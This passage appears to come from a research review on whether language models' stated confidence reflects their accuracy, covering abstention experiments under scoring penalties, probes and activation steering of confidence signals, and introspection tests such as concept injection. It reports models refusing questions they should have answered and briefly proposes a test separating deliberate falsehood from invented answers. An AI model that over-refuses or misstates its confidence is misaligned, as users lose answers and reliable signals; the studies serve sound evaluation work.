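The steady confidence is also weaker evidence of something like belief than it first appears. A model that always wrote 90 percent would pass this test, because its confidence would not respond to payoffs or anything else. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was steady but largely wrong, with a calibration error of 0.50. Confidence on individual questions could also have changed in ways that cancel out in the average.

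### Separating the decision from the question

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) had found a similar failure in six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and looked for its cause. They used four-option multiple-choice questions and varied both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, so the threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward.

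| Right answer | Wrong answer | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 0.89 |
| +1 | −4 | 0.80 |
| +4 | −1 | 0.20 |
| +8 | −1 | 0.11 |

With the last two payoffs, a model should answer every question, since even a random choice has a 0.25 chance of being right.

Telling the models about the payoffs barely helped. On GPQA, with an 8-point penalty for wrong answers, their average score rose from −3.66 to −3.47, on a scale where answering everything correctly scores 1 and refusing everything scores 0. In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so any doubt made refusing the better choice. The models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the questions. When a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, they still refused some questions.

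Wu and colleagues then replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs, such as picking one of four boxes. In the extreme version, the models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time. They could weigh a reward against a penalty, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a question and judge their own answer.

Scores improved a great deal when the researchers split the work into three separate requests, first for an answer, then for a confidence in it, and finally for a decision based on that confidence and the payoffs. With the 8-point penalty, the average score on GPQA rose to −1.31, and GPT-4o's rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave an average of −3.43, almost no improvement.

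This may be because the models calculated expected scores much more often in their written reasoning when the requests were separate. In one example, a model with a confidence of 0.95 worked out that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.55 points, and answered. In another, a model with the same confidence and payoffs wrote that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain, and refused.

Models trained to reason step by step had the same difficulty. With separate requests, o3-mini's score on GPQA rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23, but both would have scored higher by refusing every question. When the penalty was small, separate requests lowered average scores because the models kept refusing questions they should have guessed at.

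### A four-phase study of abstention

Kumaran and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They studied GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases, though the third phase used only Gemma.

In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the token-probability confidence in each answer and used another 1,000 questions to calibrate it by rescaling. They also recorded the models' stated confidence.

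In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with abstaining added as a fifth option. The prompt advised them that it was better to be "safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69 percent, compared with 64 percent when it had to answer everything. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy about the same, so its choice of which questions to skip improved accuracy modestly.

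Confidence from the first phase was a much better predictor of which questions GPT-4o would skip than a question's difficulty, its subject matter or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's decisions to answer or abstain and found the confidence at which it was equally likely to do either. This implicit threshold was 77 percent for GPT-4o, 74 percent for DeepSeek and 38.6 percent for Gemma. The prompt contained no threshold, so these differences came from the models.

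Stated confidence was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence. The decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on something that the probabilities of the answer options don't fully capture.

The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it. The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity just before it answered 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and calculated the difference between the two averages. They then used a technique called activation steering, adding this difference to the model's activity or subtracting it while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of the questions without steering, 66.5 percent with the strongest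 steering towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

Steering changed whether Gemma answered or abstained, but it is less clear that it did so by changing Gemma's confidence that its answer was right. The researchers ranked the questions by the gap between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the difference they extracted could partly represent a readiness to commit to an answer. Later work on model internals tries to separate this readiness from correctness. The researchers' statistical analysis attributed 67 percent of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining towards the answers, which is close to the decision itself.

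In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100 percent. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At any given threshold, they abstained less often when their first-phase confidence was higher.

The models followed these instructions only loosely. A model with 80 percent confidence should start to abstain when the threshold passes 80. DeepSeek came close, becoming equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 76, but Gemma reached that point at 54 and GPT-4o at 46. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when the threshold was only 10 percent, even though a random choice among the four options would be right 25 percent of the time.

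The researchers also chose models and prompts in ways that favoured a positive result. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions in the second phase. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording of the fourth-phase prompt, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100 percent abstention at a threshold of 100. This made it almost certain that the threshold would have a large effect, but didn't guarantee that confidence would matter too.

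Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that the instructed thresholds left the models' underlying confidence essentially unchanged, because first-phase confidence still predicted the decisions. But it could have predicted them even if confidence had shifted, as long as the questions kept roughly the same ranking by confidence. Token probabilities from the fourth phase can't settle this, because the probabilities of the five options sum to 1, so anything that makes abstaining more likely also makes the answers less likely. RiskEval is the better test because it recorded stated confidence alongside each penalty.

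### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The second phase tested which questions a model skips, while RiskEval tested whether it skips more questions when the penalty for errors rises. A model that always abstained below 77 percent confidence, whatever the penalty, would do well in the second phase but fail RiskEval.

The fourth phase is harder to reconcile with RiskEval, because the models in that phase did respond to a changing threshold. This may be because Kumaran and colleagues gave them the threshold, while in RiskEval they had to work out that a 10-point penalty means a threshold of 91 percent. The success of separate requests in the study by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. GPT-4o's results also fit, since it hardly reacted to payoffs in that study but did react when told what threshold to use.

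The difference in question format explains less. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple choice, with abstaining as one of the numbered options, whereas Humanity's Last Exam includes open questions. But models also ignored the payoffs on GPQA, which is multiple choice. The instructions may matter more, since one study encouraged caution and the other asked for a best answer.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give one model the same questions with only a penalty, then with the threshold for answering stated, and then with the probability of being right supplied as well. If stating the threshold corrected the model's decisions, its difficulty would have been calculating the threshold from the penalty. If it also needed the probability, it would have lacked a usable estimate of its own accuracy. If it still decided badly when given both numbers, it would have failed to apply the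 rule. The researchers would also have to vary the wording of the option to abstain separately and record the model's confidence each time.

### Stating the threshold outright

Moon ran much of this experiment on small open models. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. In the prompts, Moon told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated threshold, and offered partial credit for abstaining. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows average abstention on 500 short-answer questions.

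| Prompt | No threshold | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Abstention depended heavily on the extra line and hardly at all on the threshold. Without the line, abstention even fell slightly as the threshold rose. A researcher who tested only the 75 percent threshold with the extra line would have seen 91 percent abstention and might have mistaken it for caution about errors.

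When the 75 percent rule was stated as a points penalty instead of a threshold, the models abstained 24 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent in the table. So having to convert a penalty into a threshold was not the main obstacle for these models.

The nearly constant rate with the extra line could still be rational if a model's confidence in almost all its answers was below 50 percent. Without the line, however, models abstained at some threshold but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and on 40 percent for one version. No fixed level of confidence can justify that pattern. The threshold might have changed the model's confidence, but then that confidence would have failed the test for belief.

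Moon next supplied the missing probability by showing each model its own answer and the chance that it was correct, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Models had similarly done better in the pure gamble. Some models considered their own view of the answer as well as the stated probability, so this test doesn't fully isolate their use of the threshold.

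Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with the supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to rely on their own confidence, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon recalibrated P(True) on the same set of questions and gave the model's answer only when P(True) was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46 percent at a threshold of 50 percent to 17 percent at 75 and 4 percent at 90. At the 50 percent threshold, this scored clearly higher than letting the models decide with the extra line. But when P(True) was recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on a harder set, the confidence was wrong, and the program did worse than the models' own decisions at the 75 percent threshold.

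### Stronger models

Stronger models respond to payoffs more than these small ones do, but the wording still matters a lot. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on factual questions with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 70 percent. The prompt also asked for a confidence and listed principles such as humility and not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56 percent of the questions, compared with 97 percent when the prompt contained none of this, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 47 to 65 percent. That is still too low, because a model that followed the 70 percent rule would be right on more than 70 percent of the questions it answered.

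Telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain, with no payoffs, reduced the share of questions it answered to 29 percent. The same instruction reduced Llama 3 8B's share to 0.2 percent. When Zong and colleagues varied the payoffs, the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect than the penalty for errors, although a model maximising its expected score would respond only to the threshold set by the two together. Moon suggests that whether there is a reward for abstaining may matter more than its size.

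Kalai and colleagues tested four leading 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated thresholds. According to Moon's summary, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, as they should. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, each scored less than it would have by always abstaining. Under this scoring rule, that happens only when a model's accuracy on the questions it answers is below the threshold, so fewer than 75 percent of each model's answers were right at the 75 percent threshold. As with AA-Omniscience, the scores alone can't distinguish overconfidence from willingness to guess.

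## Studies of how confidence is represented inside the model

Test scores alone can't distinguish overconfidence from a willingness to guess, but researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for each separately. In small open models, they have found that this activity contains more information about whether an answer is right than the model's stated confidence does. They have also found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will keep its answer than of whether the answer is right, although this result is harder to interpret than it looks.

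### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often 30 to 60. In each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. These depend only on that token and the ones before it.

A probe, such as the one Tran used, estimates something from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher might run the model on 1,000 questions, save the activations at the end of each answer and record which answers were right. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. The researcher chooses weights that make the total high for right answers and low for wrong ones, then tests the probe on new questions. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the total measures how far the activations lie in that direction.

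A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by steering the model along it, as in the four-phase abstention study. If adding a multiple of the direction to the activations raises stated confidence and subtracting it lowers stated confidence, the direction has a causal effect.

### When a model works out its confidence

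A model could compute its confidence only when asked, or it could compute it while answering and use the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and finally the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. At the line break the model has not yet processed the instructions, so any confidence signal there must have formed without a request.

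Steering at the line break changed the confidence the model then stated, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon had the most effect in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers also replaced the line-break activations of a high-confidence question with those of a low-confidence question. The model then stated lower confidence in the same answer to the same question. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not lower stated confidence, so the line-break activations don't just store the content of the answer.

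Next, using a shorter prompt, the researchers stopped the final colon from drawing on earlier parts of the text. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed the stated confidence about 10 percent of the time, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed the stated confidence about 21 percent of the time. The model therefore seems to use a stored assessment instead of judging the answer again.

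The model probably doesn't rely only on the stored assessment, since the block left most ratings unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. The researchers think storage near the answer is the main route but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

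The stored signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38 percent. Steering just before the answer, where the model chooses its first token, did not affect stated confidence.

### Commitment and correctness

A signal stored near an answer could represent how likely the answer is to be right or how ready the model is to give it. Kumaran (2026) tried to distinguish between these in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first phase, a model answers a question and then states its confidence in a separate request, with no mention of abstaining. In the second phase, it sees the question and its answer again, and either commits to the answer, which will go to a user, or abstains. Unlike the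 four-phase abstention study, this design fixes the answer before the model can abstain.

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on two sets of questions and four reasoning models on four sets. Qwen 3 235B was in both groups, with reasoning switched off and on. For each kind of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating answers the model committed to from those it withheld. The table shows both AUROCs for the models without reasoning, on factual questions with four options.

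| Model | Verbal classes, correctness | Verbal classes, commitment | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across both sets of questions, the median gap between commitment and correctness was +0.13 for verbal classes, +0.20 for confidence stated as a number and +0.02 for token-probability confidence. The figure for stated numbers excludes one case in which Gemma 4 wrote 100 almost every time. Some token-probability gaps were much larger than the median, at 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o on the factual questions. In the reasoning models, the gap for verbal classes was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. The pattern also held when Kumaran removed the advice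 to be cautious from the second prompt.

### Whether the gap shows a readiness to commit

Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions much better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80 percent confidence in half of its answers and 60 percent in the other half, and withholds every answer below 70 percent. Its confidence predicts which answers it withholds with an AUROC of 1. But the AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because 20 percent of the high-confidence answers are wrong and 60 percent of the low-confidence answers are right.

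Kumaran recognises this problem and describes a rival account, in which stated confidence is a noisy reading of a truth signal and the model abstains when the reading falls below a threshold. In the account Kumaran prefers, stated confidence also includes a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

To decide between the accounts, Kumaran used token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the truth signal, predicted stated confidence from it with a linear regression, and subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence. Kumaran argues that if the rival account were true, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. For verbal classes, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, which is about chance, and 0.64 for abstention.

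This does not exclude the rival account, because in that account the model applies its threshold to the noisy reading. Suppose the truth signal is 65 and the threshold is 70. With noise of +10, the model states 75 and answers. With noise of −10, it states 55 and abstains. The noise therefore predicts abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

The analysis would work if the noise affected only the stated confidence and not the later decision, but the two probably share errors because both come from the same model considering the same question and answer. A model that overestimates its knowledge of opera will state high confidence in its answers about opera and also commit to them. The same mistaken estimate of correctness explains both, without any separate readiness to commit.

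Token-probability confidence is also a weak proxy, since it explained at most 16 percent of the variation in stated confidence. Kumaran's best evidence is that in several cases the unexplained part of stated confidence was lower for right answers than for wrong ones, so it can't simply be extra information about whether the answer is right. But misleading questions could also cause this pattern, if a plausible wrong answer raises both the model's estimate that it is right and its willingness to commit to it.

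Kumaran also fitted probes to Gemma 4's activations just after its answer. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. So the activations after the answer largely predict the decision before any mention of abstaining. It is less surprising that the decision is easier to predict than correctness, because the decision depends on the model's own activations, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have.

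In a steering test, Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with the direction for token-probability confidence. Using the remainder to steer towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained on only 15 percent of questions. The internal state behind stated confidence therefore seems to help control whether the model abstains, which a credence should also do.

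Changing the penalty for errors would be a better way to separate the two accounts, because a readiness to commit should fall as the penalty rises, while an estimate of correctness should not. The experiment needs a model that abstains more as the penalty rises. The models in RiskEval hardly did, so their readiness to commit may not have changed, and the results can't settle the matter.

Kumaran's practical warning holds under either explanation. Gemma 4's verbal confidence on factual questions is a good predictor of whether the model would withhold the answer, but it gives users almost no information about whether the answer is right.

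### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Stated confidence might be a poor guide because the model has no better information, or because the stated number doesn't reflect the information it has. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mostly as base models.

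Each model attempted every question 50 times to establish its success rate, and a probe was then fitted to predict that rate from activations recorded before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it had to rate its chances without solving the problem.

The researchers compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so by this measure the two signals were almost unrelated.

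Comparing one accuracy direction with one confidence direction can be misleading, because probes with different weights can predict the same quantity. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each. When they removed all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 percent of its predictive power. When they removed all ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent. The two signals are mostly separate but overlap a little.

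The relationship also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions by subtracting averages, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence, and −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. They suggest that reasoning about the problem interferes with judging confidence. But they asked for the rating first and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

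Steering moved Llama's average stated confidence on maths problems from 45 percent to between 18 and 86 percent. The steering directions came from prompts that told the model how confident to be, for example to stay below 20 for most problems, so they may partly represent compliance with such instructions.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the model to state roughly that number. Mistral's ECE on maths problems fell from 0.35 to 0.03. This is good evidence that the activations contain a usable estimate of accuracy, but weaker evidence that the model has a belief about its accuracy and misreports it, because the researchers needed the right answers to build the probe. The probe also reads the activations before the model answers, so it may measure how hard a problem is rather than how well the evidence supports a particular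 answer.

In Cacioli's trivia test of Gemma 3 4B, six probes at different layers and tokens had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence. The best probe was at a middle layer, on the last token of the answer.

### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B that make the models state high confidence in wrong answers. After a model had given a wrong answer with high confidence, they replaced that answer with the right one and asked for a confidence rating again. They focused on cases where the rating fell sharply, meaning that the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one, and traced which components caused the difference.

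A small part of each model accounted for most of its preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6 percent of the total, removed 74 to 79 percent of that preference. These components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

Adjusting ten of these components while the model rated its answers greatly improved calibration. On one set of factual questions, this steering reduced Llama's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02 and its Brier score from 0.50 to 0.16. But steering may simply have lowered all the ratings, without making the model better at recognising its errors. A model that is right 20 percent of the time and always states 20 percent confidence would also have a Brier score of 0.16, with an ECE of zero.

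Zhao and colleagues also report that the components responded to the answer in the prompt largely regardless of whether it was right. The components seem to raise confidence in general, which is most harmful when the answer is wrong.

### Whether a model registers that it is guessing

People usually know when they are guessing. The best-known evidence of something similar in language models comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

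The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active mainly on known entities, such as "Michael Jordan", and another mainly on unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, decline almost every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise said it didn't know. The features came from the base model but affected the chat model, so post-training may have taught the model to decline by using a signal it already had.

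This steering was about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so it doesn't show that the model relies on the features in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues have one result that doesn't depend on strong steering. The model declined far fewer questions when they altered its weights so that it could no longer write to the unknown-entity direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines whether Gemma 2 2B relies on the same two features in ordinary use.

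A model may also recognise a name without knowing the answer, as when it recognises a basketball player but has to guess his birthday. The rate of made-up answers also varies with the kind of fact. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented entities, using 15 relations between a subject and a fact about it. Models made up answers more often when the relation was close to linear, meaning that roughly the same simple transformation leads from any subject to its answer. Such a transformation can produce a plausible answer even for a subject the model knows nothing about. The paper doesn't show that this process causes the errors, but it may help explain why models sometimes answer even when they detect an unknown name.

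Some errors resemble false beliefs more than guesses, in that the model's probabilities show little sign of doubt. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist. Associations with Elon Musk grew stronger from layer to layer of the model, until Musk was much more probable than Ganor as the answer.

None of these experiments tests whether a model that makes something up is deceiving its user, or whether features related to deception are active when it does so. An unknown-entity feature indicates missing knowledge, whereas a liar believes her statement is false. A proper test would compare cases where a model knows the answer but is told to give a false one with cases where it doesn't know the answer and invents one. It would also need a fiction-writing task, because a feature that is active in all three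 cases might represent invention rather than deception.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe can find information that doesn't affect a model's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and stated confidence from the token after the line break, even though steering there had no effect. An AUROC of 0.84 for a probe therefore doesn't mean that the model could easily state its confidence that well, or that it uses the information to decide whether to answer. Whether any of these internal signals amount to introspection is a separate question.

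Nearly all the internal evidence comes from open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't record the activations of closed models. Kumaran could test GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash only through their outputs. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 may have a smaller gap between their internal accuracy signal and the confidence score they write. Anthropic could check this by fitting the same kinds of probe.

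## Tests of whether a model has special access to its own uncertainty

A model can report its confidence accurately without using any information about its own states. In the earlier calibration example, a model stated 15 percent confidence in each of its answers about obscure people's birthdays, and 15 percent of them were right. It could have learned from text that hardly anyone knows such birthdays, and another model could give the same figure for the same reason.

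Introspective access requires information that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you say and do.

In a stricter test, researchers give model B the same outside data about model A that A has, such as thousands of A's past answers. Both models then predict what A will do, or whether A's next answer will be right. If A predicts itself better than an equally capable B does, A may be using information that B can't get. If B predicts A equally well, A's accurate reports about itself are not evidence of special access.

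### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test on simple behaviours in *Looking Inward*. In one example, a model has to predict the second character of the response it would give if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to reply without any written reasoning.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour, using the same kind and number of examples for each, and tested both on new sets of prompts. Llama was correct 48.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 31.8 percent. When both were trained to predict GPT-4o instead, GPT-4o was correct 49.4 percent of the time and Llama 36.6 percent. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. With more training data, GPT-4o's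 accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

Part of the study directly tests whether a model can predict its own uncertainty. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should give "a" a 70 percent chance of being the second character of its answer. The training data contained only the models' most likely behaviour, not these frequencies. Even so, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training to predict another model reduced it only to 21.3.

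Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then extracting the second character. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this would give a model information that outsiders lack. But they point out that the model would only need to run its usual computation and use the result, without representing anything about its own states.

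The advantage also disappeared on harder tasks, including one much more closely related to confidence than predicting the second character of a word. When the models had to predict whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised another objection, that Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because no other model is as similar to Llama. A fairer test would compare Llama's predictions about itself with those of a very similar model. They compared 21 open models, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

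Researchers took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how much more probability a model assigned to the grammatical one. They also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. Its answers predicted its own probabilities only weakly, and no better than they predicted those of other models in the same family. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result.

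This is good evidence that the models' answers about grammar don't draw on special access to their probabilities. It is weaker evidence against introspection in general, because the prompts asked about English, not about the model. A model can pick the better sentence by applying what it has read about grammar. These models also weren't trained to predict their own behaviour, as Binder's were.

### Predicting one's own correctness

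Tests of whether a model can predict its own errors are more relevant to stated confidence. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU correctly. The models saw only the questions. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent accuracy.

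This near-tie is less informative than it looks, because Llama answered about 78 percent of MMLU questions correctly. A program that always predicted success would have scored about the same as both models. AUROC would be a better measure. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged more accurately than Llama whether both models' answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which matters more in that version than any special access.

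Another problem with such comparisons, identified by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) in *Masked by Consensus*, is that similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their study, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions. Gemma's information about whether it knows an answer is therefore a good guide to whether Llama knows it, even if that information is only about Gemma.

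In one study, researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and question set, but still none on maths problems. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they have memorised but find the same maths problems hard.

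Choosing questions this way may exaggerate the advantage, because when the two models have opposite results, any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed is misleading about the other model. But this effect requires Gemma's activations to contain information specific to Gemma, so the result still suggests that models have some private information about what they know. It doesn't show that they use this information when they state a confidence, since researchers trained the probes to find it.

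Singh and colleagues found that an apparent success in another experiment didn't require private information. Earlier researchers had given models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the true answer persisted inside the model. They sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial codes for the two competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome".

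### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's activations without changing the text. Lindsey told Claude in a prompt that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. While Claude responded, Lindsey used activation steering to add the pattern for a concept, such as "dust".

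A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time with the best injection layer and strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything but said that the ocean remained calm.

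In another experiment, closer to a model's judgment of its own answers, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in Claude's reply where it made no sense and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before that reply, Claude tended to say it had meant the word. This suggests that Claude used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, and didn't just reread the conversation.

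Later studies reproduced the detection result in open models but found simpler explanations for parts of it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts. At its best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54 percent of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14 percent at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The model seems to have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

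At one of the settings where detection worked well, injections also made Qwen claim in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. So some of its reports of injected thoughts could come from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is real, because Qwen reported injections more often than it made such false claims.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell an injected thought from an odd prompt. They told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts. General sensitivity to anything unusual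 would explain these results, though they don't rule out introspection.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to detect a change to a model's activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the base model OLMo 3 32B which one. In the most favourable setting, it was right 89.6 percent of the time, where chance is 11.1 percent. But a simple probe was right 98.3 percent of the time very early in the model's training, when the model itself was still at chance, and 37 percent of the time in an untrained network. Such changes are easy to detect, so detecting them doesn't show that a model can inspect its other states.

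None of these injections concerned uncertainty. Doubt about a birthday arises normally when a model processes a question, and it may leave a much less obvious trace than a large artificial change. The experiments that altered stored confidence signals are more relevant, because altering those signals changed the confidence the model stated. Whether this causal link counts as introspection depends on how introspection is defined.

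### Two definitions and one "80 percent"

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a minimal definition under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, so the report did not meet the definition. They also asked it to write a sentence about elephants and infer from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. When Gemini answered correctly, the report met the definition, because the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had led to the answer.

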